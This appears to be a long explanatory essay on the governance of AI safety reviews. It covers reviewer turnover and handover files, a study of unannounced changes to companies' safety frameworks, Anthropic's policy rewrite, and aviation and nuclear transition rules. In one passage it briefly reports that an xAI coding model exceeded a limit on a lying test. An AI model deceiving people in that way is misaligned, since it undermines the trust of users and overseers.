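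Some evidence on planned rotation comes from financial auditing. American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down from that role after five years, because a long relationship might make the auditor too trusting, but the new partner then has to learn the client's business. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that the quality of American audits declined as partners stayed longer, and little evidence that rotation improved it. Early, unscheduled changes of partner were more disruptive than mandatory ones, for which firms could prepare.

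Results from China were more favorable to rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first year. Perhaps departing partners took more care because they knew someone would soon review their work.

These studies modestly support rotating reviewers and more strongly support planning the rotation. AI reviewers would probably lose more in a handover than auditors do, because their criteria are vaguer than accounting rules and their records are thinner than the files auditors have from previous years. The American rule requires the partners in charge of an audit to rotate but lets much of the team stay. A developer could similarly give whoever signs off on a release a fixed term and keep its experienced testers.

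### How often a team of three loses someone

Suppose three people review Kestrel and each has a 30% chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that the team loses at least one of them within t years is

1 − 0.7³ᵗ.

For a six-week review, t is 6/52 and the chance is about 12%. Over a full year, it is about 66%. The table also gives the chance that all three have left, in which case nobody who took part in the original decision remains.

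| Time since the decision | At least one of the three has left | All three have left |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| Six months | 41% | 0.4% |
| One year | 66% | 3% |
| Two years | 88% | 13% |
| Three years | 96% | 28% |

The team that started Kestrel's review will probably finish it, but a different team will probably review next year's model. Even if the developer ran four six-week reviews a year, it would spend 28 of the 52 weeks between reviews, so more than half of the departures would happen then. Most continuity is therefore lost between reviews, when no one notices because no case is open.

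A larger team is more likely to retain someone who remembers earlier reviews. With nine reviewers and the same departure rate, the chance that all nine original reviewers have left after three years is only 2%.

These figures assume that reviewers leave independently of one another, which is false when managers reorganize or close a team. Suppose the 30% came entirely from reorganizations that replaced all three reviewers at once. The chance of losing at least one reviewer in a year would fall from 66% to 30%, but the chance of losing all three would rise from 3% to 30%. The average departure rate would be the same in both cases, so a developer that reports one should also say how many of its current reviewers took part in the previous review.

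### A handover for Kestrel

The developer should have its reviewers update the handover file each time they make a decision. If they wait until someone resigns, they will have forgotten some of their reasons, and a reviewer who is removed may get no chance to write anything.

For each decision, the file should give the verdict, the evidence, the reasons and the names of those who disagreed. The reviewers also need a separate record of how they read each criterion, arranged by its wording, because a successor will want to look up "carrying out" without searching through every past case. Points that the team has argued over and resolved go on a list, with the grounds on which a later reviewer could reopen them. Kestrel's list might include these:

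| Question | What the team settled | Why | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an attempt with one minor error count as "carrying out" the procedure? | No | Specialists thought any error would ruin the real product | Evidence that the real procedure tolerates such errors |
| May volunteers use paid software? | Only if a novice could buy it without a license | The trial should match what a novice could get | A change in what is on sale |
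| Are the volunteers too unmotivated to represent real attackers? | No, by two votes to one | A cash prize made most of them use all their time | Data showing that a larger prize raises success rates |
| Does an interval that ends at 12.1 points call for extra safeguards? | No | The decision rule allows anything below 15 | A pooled result that reaches 15 |

The divided vote is worth keeping on record. If the developer recorded only the majority's answer, a successor who shared the minority's doubt would think it was new, and one who didn't would never learn that an earlier reviewer had been worried.

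Fixed terms should overlap. With three-year terms that end in different years, the team would plan to replace only one member at a time, and each newcomer could start two months before the predecessor left. The two-month overlap adds about 6% to reviewers' salary costs. At a 30% annual departure rate, however, only about a third of reviewers would complete a three-year term, so each reviewer also needs a deputy who knows the current case.

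The best use of the overlap is to test the file. The newcomer reads the evidence from several old cases, with the verdicts hidden, and uses the record of readings to decide each one. If the newcomer reaches a different answer, the two reviewers can find out whether the file left out a reason or they disagree, which is much harder to tell after the predecessor leaves.

Published methods can replace some of what people would otherwise have to remember. In November 2026 the US center released draft guidance on trials that measure how much a model helps its users, like the one Kestrel underwent, and asked for comments by February 22, 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft. A new tester can learn from such guidance how to run a trial, but not why the previous team thought a particular result was good enough.

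Someone outside the reviewing office should hold a dated copy of the file. In May 2026 the US government announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department deleted its web page about the agreements that same month and never explained why. A new manager who dislikes an old decision could delete the reasons for it just as easily.

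If superiors remove a reviewer while a case is open, the developer should tell the outside approver the same day and give the reason. The removed reviewer's provisional verdict should stay in the file, and the successor should have to respond to it in writing. Even when companies can't discuss personnel matters in public, they can disclose that the reviewer changed and whether the verdict changed afterwards.

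### When a newcomer thinks a settled point is wrong

This approach could preserve mistakes. A newcomer hasn't spent years defending the old answer and may be the first to see what is wrong with it. The Chinese audit results support this, as do cases in which conference committees found errors in proofs that other committees had accepted. A list of settled points could also intimidate a junior reviewer into keeping quiet.

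But newcomers are often wrong too. Suppose 10 of the 100 settled points in the file are mistaken. A perceptive new reviewer might object to 8 of those 10, but also to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 26 objections, about 31%, would be right. That is far too many to ignore, but a developer that changed its answer after every objection would introduce more errors than it removed.

A second reader can help the developer tell which objections are right. The developer gives the disputed points to someone who hasn't heard the objections, mixed with other points so that they don't stand out. If this reader is as accurate as the newcomer and makes independent mistakes, they will object to about 6.4 of the 8 real errors and 3.6 of the 18 sound points. About 64% of the objections that both people raise will be right. The second reader will also miss one or two real errors, so points on which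 the two disagree should stay open to later review.

Newcomers should therefore be free to question anything, but should need a confirmed mistake or new evidence to change a verdict. A plain mistake, such as a miscounted recording or a test run on the wrong version of the model, should be corrected as soon as somebody confirms it. New evidence should go through the six steps for changing a criterion during a review. If a newcomer would only have judged the same facts differently, the settled reading should stand for the current model, and the developer should consider the objection when it next revises its criteria.

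A new director should follow the same rule as a new tester. Kestrel's developer could require the second reader to agree before a director reopens a settled point. This would avoid the gap that the FDA's "reevaluation" clause leaves for a new division head.

There should be an exception for serious danger. If a newcomer believes that a settled reading is about to let a dangerous model through, waiting for the next revision could be disastrous, so the developer should apply the stricter reading at once, with the same 30-day limit as any other tightening. If the approver rejects the objection, it should remain on the list under the newcomer's name so that the next reviewer with the same worry will know someone has raised it before.

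## Revising the criteria between reviews and publishing what changed

Objections that reviewers put off during a review have to wait until the developer next revises its safety framework. That is usually a better time to deal with them, because no release depends on the answer. But a revision can alter dozens of commitments at once, and few people will compare the long old and new versions line by line, so most rely on the developer's summary of the changes.

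In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measures how much such a reader would miss.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Twelve companies have published a framework, and Zhu collected the public versions along with each company's account of each revision. Seven of the companies had revised theirs at least once, for nineteen revisions in all. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

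A commitment is any statement in which the company adopts a practice, whether the verb is "must" or "may". Zhu defines a material change the same way as in Kestrel's review, so weakening "will" to "may" counts as one. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" also counts, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" does not, because the rule applies with or without the example.

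For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

| Category | What the company's account does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Identifies the change and its direction | Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
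| Partly announced | Mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve; its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Does not mention the change | OpenAI had committed to enabling outside research and government access to its models, and made this optional |

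The strict silent revision rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them fully, 31 partly and 27 not at all. The unannounced share was 31%, or 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced.

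### What the companies' accounts left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
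| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them.

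Longer explanations were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but omitted 27 changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. There was no clear difference between narratives and itemized changelogs.

A redline, or marked-up copy of the text, shows what changed much better than a written summary. Anthropic published one for version 3.1 in April 2026, and it shows all five material changes. Someone who read only the two written summaries would have missed one of these changes and learned only part of another. However, a redline also marks every trivial edit, and Anthropic published nothing that stated the direction of two of the five changes.

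Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure overstates the frameworks' decline because it leaves out the 173 commitments the companies added. Including them lowers the share to 48%. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another. Without these mixed cases, the original share would be 70% instead of 75%.

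By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed when they weakened it.

Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But an edit to Meta's framework narrowed it to exclude models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them.

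### How far to trust the figures

Zhu and a set of AI models did all the coding. Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass and then repeated it three times, and Zhu settled the disputed entries. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.6 on whether a company had announced a change, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Related models can also make the same mistakes, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

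The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined every entry on which the repeated passes disagreed, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Most of the corrections moved changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which affects only the lenient rate.

Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a reader only needs to know that something in a section has changed, the strict rate drops to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

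None of this proves that companies hide changes on purpose, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The people who write a changelog tend to describe the broad themes they had in mind, and they may be more enthusiastic about a new safeguard than about a deleted sentence. There are no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its framework

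Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the company's promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends protecting models against theft by foreign states, which the old framework would have required at higher levels of danger. The company also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which a model would have reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. That same month, the company had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that threshold.

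In return, Anthropic promised two kinds of publication. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

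Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, instead presents it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. The old framework would then have called for security that could withstand attacks by states, which Karnofsky did not think the company could achieve in time without halting or nearly halting development. Staff worked urgently toward the earlier, more attainable goals, but the later ones were so daunting that they did little to guide anyone's work.

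Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in what he calls the "grey zone", where they can't make a strong case that the risk is low or that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that if a company paused in this position, the rest of the world would probably see it as crying wolf.

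### The criticism of the rewrite

GovAI's first reaction was negative. Under the old framework, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to loosen their own frameworks. It was concerned, too, that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because the new policy requires outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances.

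Some critics felt misled about how binding the old promise was, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. The promise had been getting weaker since October 2024. The original framework committed Anthropic to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", although later text still required a pause in some cases. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. According to GovAI, the same version widened an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

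GovAI came to view the rewrite more favorably after studying it more closely. It reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception later, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI preferred the last option because it considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company would not follow.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was skeptical of Anthropic's new Risk Reports at first, but later wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example. Anthropic's first report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. When the company discovered the gap, it raised its published rating of the risk in February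 from "very low" to "low".

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the fear that a company without a binding promise would never stop. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which had not changed since July, offers little guidance on such a pause. Except in a few situations that depend on competitors, it commits the company only to "strongly consider pausing", so it gives outsiders no criterion for judging whether the pause ends too soon.

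### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs

OpenAI replaced the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and published a changelog of twelve numbered items. It openly listed some changes that loosened the framework, including the exception for cases where a competitor releases an unprotected model.

The changelog did not mention a footnote that affects many releases. Under it, if a model is below the High threshold, any smaller or fine-tuned model that OpenAI makes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This may be sensible, since repeating every test on each small variant would waste reviewers' time. But fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove them, and OpenAI gave no reason that critics could test against the evidence.

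Zhu classed 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments in this revision as weakenings. Practice does not necessarily weaken with the text. OpenAI made outside access optional in its framework, but it has since let several outside groups test its models, some of them working from inside the company. It could still end these arrangements without breaking the framework.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, reworded the threshold for the first level of automated AI research. Previously, a model reached that level if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new text covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

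Deleting the dates lets the baseline move. If AI progress has already sped up by half since 2024, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate is only a 33% increase over the current rate, which a reviewer could decide is not substantial. Deleting "can" may matter even more before a release, because a model that nobody has yet used for research could not meet the new wording, however capable it was.

There may have been a good reason for removing the figure. Anthropic found a similar threshold so hard to apply that it has redefined it twice. But "sharpened" is a poor description of replacing a number with an adjective, because readers of the announcement would probably have assumed the criterion had become more exact.

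Google DeepMind did better in April 2026. Version 3.1 came with an itemized list and had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions. It strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, but the company fully announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

### When loosening is learning and when it is convenience

Karnofsky objects to treating every loosened commitment as a betrayal. He writes that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but he doesn't think every policy should be hard to change. He is right that a framework nobody dares to correct will accumulate mistakes. But it is often hard to tell good reasons for a change from convenient ones.

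A useful test of a revision is whether the developer already knew its reason for the change when it made the original commitment. The collective action problem was known well before 2026. Karnofsky quotes a 2023 proposal for frameworks like Anthropic's that discussed what to do if careful companies slowed down and others did not. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. But Anthropic learned about the grey zone from experience. The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause would alarm the world into action, though it is no reason to think that the models are safer.

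A revision should also be judged by what the old criterion was about to require. The rewrite looks convenient by this test, because Anthropic expected to reach thresholds that would have forced it to pause, and it removed the entry-level threshold just as that became hard to rule out. But loosening a criterion early is better than waiting until a model has failed it, because critics have time to object and the company can argue for the change without a launch at stake. Karnofsky gives a different reason for not waiting, which is that a last-minute change might have done more to encourage a race to the bottom among developers.

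A developer that has really learned something should be willing to make a prediction that could prove it wrong. Anthropic is betting that public goals will drive safety work about as well as the threat of a pause did, which Karnofsky calls "very much an open question". The company could settle it by saying in advance how many goals it expects to meet on time and which commitments it would restore if it falls short. In one encouraging early result, the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

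The rewrite seems to partly reflect what Anthropic learned and partly admit that it would not have kept its promise. The admission makes the framework more honest, but it leaves the public with less protection than the old text offered, at least on paper. Unannounced changes are harder to defend because outsiders have no stated reason to examine, so they cannot credit the developer with having learned anything.

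### The duties in California and Europe

Zhu describes two sets of rules that already cover revisions. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the phrase. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, write a changelog explaining how and why each update changed the text, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

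A developer could satisfy both with an account that omits most of what changed. "We made our safeguard requirements more flexible" is a justification, and arguably a description of how the text changed, but it could cover one edit or thirty. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of an improvement.

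The June 2026 revision of xAI's framework is a harder case, because Zhu found 44 material changes and no explanation for them. One change replaced the 50% limit on the MASK lying test, which one of xAI's coding models had exceeded in August 2025, with general language about whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu does not allege that xAI broke the law, and the search may have missed an explanation from the company.

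Zhu proposes that the law should also require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. If each of Anthropic's 86 changes took ten minutes to write up, the list would take about 14 hours, much less time than the company spent rewriting the document.

A more serious objection is that the duty could discourage good revisions. A developer that must publish a list of 56 weakenings may leave its framework alone, or write the next one so vaguely that later changes in practice never require a change in the text. Courts create a similar incentive when they make agencies explain departures from clear statements but not from vague ones. This is a reason to pair the duty with pressure for exact criteria, but it does not outweigh the benefit, because at present anyone who audits a company against its current framework accepts every earlier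 silent change as the starting point.

Developers would also classify their own changes, and some would label a loosening as a clarification. That matters less if readers can compare the old and new wordings, as critics did when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025.

The old versions have to stay online too. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations, has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the site that hosts it. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed, but they can't check it against the earlier versions.

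### A revision of Kestrel's framework

Kestrel's developer could revise its criteria every March and September and publish a draft a month before each revision. Fixed dates make it harder to time a change to suit a particular launch. If the developer needed a change sooner, it would have to follow the six steps for changing a criterion during a review.

With the draft, the developer publishes a redline and a record of every material change. The entries might look like this:

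| Old text | New text | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval for the rise in novices' success must be below 15 points | The estimated rise must be below 10 points | Mixed | The current rule is hard to explain and requires large trials |
| Two graders mark every recording | Two graders mark a random half of the recordings, and one marks the rest | Looser | The graders agreed on 97% of recordings in the last four trials |
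| Outside testers may have access before release | Outside testers will have access at least two weeks before release | Stricter | Last year, outside testers found two flaws after release |

Anthropic has written some entries of this quality. In July 2026 it explained that it would show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as it had previously promised. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Staff could see exactly what they had lost and judge the reasons for themselves. Anthropic's archive of safety goals is also a good model, because it keeps the original wording, target date and outcome of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed.

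The people who drafted the revision will overlook some changes, so someone who has not seen their record should compare the two texts and make a separate list. An AI model could help with this. Suppose the drafters list 40 material changes, the second reader lists 36, and 30 appear on both lists. If the two work independently, the likely total is

40 × 36 / 30 = 48.

Together the two readers have found 46 changes, so about two are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, since both readers are likely to overlook the same obscure footnotes. If only 15 changes appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 96, and the developer should have the whole comparison redone.

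Finally, the developer applies the draft to past cases. The developer should include models that failed as well as ones that passed, and choose them before anyone works out the new verdicts. Suppose it tries the proposed 10-point rule on Kestrel and three earlier models, Osprey, Heron and Merlin.

| Model | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Rise in points (95% interval) | Old rule | Proposed rule |
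|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 40 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 4 (−4.1 to 12.1) | Pass | Pass |
| Osprey | 40 of 200 | 58 of 200 | 9 (0.6 to 17.4) | Fail | Pass |
| Heron | 40 of 200 | 66 of 200 | 13 (4.4 to 21.6) | Fail | Fail |
| Merlin | 160 of 800 | 244 of 800 | 10.5 (6.3 to 14.7) | Pass | Fail |

A headline that the limit had fallen from 15 points to 10 would misleadingly suggest an improvement in safety, because the proposed rule ignores uncertainty. It would pass Osprey, whose true effect could easily be above 15. In a trial with 200 volunteers in each group and a 20% success rate without the model, it would pass a model with a true rise of exactly 15 points about 12% of the time, compared with roughly 2.5% under the old rule. It would also fail Merlin, whose developer paid for a trial large enough to show that the rise was below 15.

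The developer should probably withdraw this change and try to explain the old rule more clearly. If it has good evidence that even a 10-point rise is dangerous, it could keep the interval and lower the limit to 10. Kestrel, Osprey, Heron and Merlin would then all fail, and the developer would have to decide whether the new limit applies to the two already on the market.

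## Deciding which models the revised criteria apply to

Before Kestrel's developer lowers its limit to 10 points, it needs a transition rule stating which version of the criteria applies to models already under review or released.

The developer could judge each model by the criteria in force when its review began. This protects everyone who relied on those criteria, but it leaves models on the market that the developer would not approve today. Applying the new criteria to every model immediately avoids that problem, but it can make weeks of completed testing useless. The developer could also keep the old criteria for existing models and list the circumstances in which the new ones would apply instead.

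The question comes up often because developers revise their frameworks quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. At least one new version would have taken effect during any six-week review that began from February 24 to May 25. Aviation and nuclear regulators have more experience with transition rules because aircraft designs and power plants stay in use for decades.

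### Fixing the rules on the application date

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), ordinarily requires the design to meet the rules in effect on the day the manufacturer applied. The manufacturer can then spend years on the design without worrying that the FAA will change the rules.

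This protection expires with the application, which lasts five years for an airliner and three for most other aircraft, unless the manufacturer shows at the start that it needs longer. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can either apply again under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new date for the rules, which for an airliner can be no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. If the manufacturer applied in January 2020 and got the certificate in March 2027, the airliner would have to meet the rules of March 2022 or later.

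A manufacturer may choose to meet a newer rule, but it must then meet any other new rule that the FAA finds directly related. This stops it from picking only the convenient parts of an update.

When an aircraft design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover adequately, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires these conditions to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. The FAA can thus address the new feature without using it as a reason to raise the standard for the whole aircraft.

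### Changed versions of approved designs

Manufacturers often modify an approved design instead of starting again. The FAA's 2000 rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, responded to a trend toward fewer completely new designs. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title explains that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft.

The eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* requires a change to an aircraft, and the areas the change affects, to meet the rules in effect when the manufacturer applies to make it. The manufacturer can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the part in question, or that meeting the latest rules would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles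 of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

The point about assumptions would apply well to AI. A developer might add a single tool to an approved model without retraining it. If the original reviewers assumed users would not have that tool, their verdict would no longer cover the product.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing applied to certify the fourth generation, the MAX, on June 30, 2012, and received approval in March 2017, less than four months before the five years ran out. The final report on the aircraft by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes 201 significant changes from the previous version. The FAA found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the latest rules applied unless Boeing qualified for an exception. The finished aircraft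 met a mixture of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between.

The design changes made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor data contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

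After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs. The rule was too narrow because it covers only each change and the areas affected by it. The sensor system was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so the rule did not require anyone to re-examine how the sensor affected MCAS. The review recommended extending the rule to areas that affect a change.

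An AI developer could make the same mistake by fine-tuning a model and keeping the misuse filter that reviewers had approved. That filter might not recognize dangerous answers from the fine-tuned model.

Boeing also reused an old assumption about how quickly pilots react. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to notice a malfunction and three to react, and the three-second figure dates from the 1960s. Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, only a little over one degree in those four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

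Boeing also won an exception from the latest rule on crew alerts. Most newer airliners have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to handle first. Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical, and a 2012 company presentation discussed "how to structure our cost story" for the FAA. Some experts believe such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

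It is less clear that certifying the MAX as a new design would have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts, who all said it would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the aircraft had avoided many newer safety rules. The House staff thought a full review might have examined the aircraft as a whole.

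Lack of information probably mattered at least as much as old rules. MCAS was a new feature, so nobody had approved it decades earlier. The FAA's technical staff did not fully understand it, because separate groups had each received only some of the details. A new certificate would not have fixed that. But treating the MAX as a variation on an old aircraft made it easier for Boeing's engineers to think of MCAS as a minor addition.

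The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA officials also disagreed about how to apply the rule, and that nobody had clearly defined important terms such as "affect". A transition rule for AI models could have the same problem if it depends on whether a modification is "significant".

### Attempts to fix the aircraft rules

International regulators have proposed measuring each new version of an aircraft against a "reference type design", an earlier version that met a single edition of the standards in full. If the total difference became large enough, the manufacturer would need a new certificate, even if the latest change was small. AI developers could use a fixed reference model in the same way to catch a series of updates that each add only a point or two of risk.

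The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, explains how this could work in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), although it does not generally favor the idea. It points out that many significant changes take longer than the five-year application period, and that manufacturers might abandon some planned safety improvements if the reference design had to meet newer rules whenever a project overran. The committee also wants manufacturers that claim a rule is impractical to show that their aircraft is adequately safe without it, and proposes a public comment process for these exceptions.

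Congress instead set a deadline in a 2020 law, which barred the FAA from certifying any aircraft without modern crew alerts after December 27, 2022, but exempted MAX aircraft already in service. The deadline threatened the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two new versions still awaiting certification. Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022) describes a bill to let them use the same alerts as the versions in service. Congress approved the waiver, and AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Congress also required Boeing to retrofit all MAX aircraft within three years. The retrofit included a third source of data on the wing's angle and a switch to silence persistent alarms.

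This seems better than the original deadline, which would have treated two similar aircraft differently because one finished its review later. The retrofit also improved the aircraft already in service. However, companies may take a deadline less seriously if they expect Congress to waive it. Deciding each case separately also has risks. In AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*, an FAA safety engineer worries that a proposal to do so would leave critical decisions to negotiations between FAA and Boeing managers.

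### New requirements for licensed nuclear plants

Owners of nuclear plants have long complained about requirements that change after they have started building. A "backfit" is a change that the regulator imposes on a plant it has already approved. The first American rule on backfits, in 1970, was a response to "rapid changes in technology" that kept producing new safety features, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987). With some exceptions, the rule allowed the regulator to require a backfit only if it would provide substantial additional protection.

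That left room for arguments about what counted as a backfit. In the mid-1980s GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed a more precise definition. GAO also wanted a designated official to approve each backfit based on a documented analysis.

The current rule, the eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization, whether they result from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one. So a new official who reads an old requirement more strictly than a predecessor did can't impose that reading on a licensed plant without justifying it. None of the AI developers' frameworks discussed so far has an equivalent rule.

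Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or national security, and that the increase justifies the cost. The analysis considers factors such as the change in the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down, and whether the new equipment makes the plant more complicated to run.

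The NRC can skip this test in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its license, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection is adequate.

It must still document its reasons, but in an emergency it can do so after acting. If there are several ways to comply or reach adequate protection, the owner can normally choose among them.

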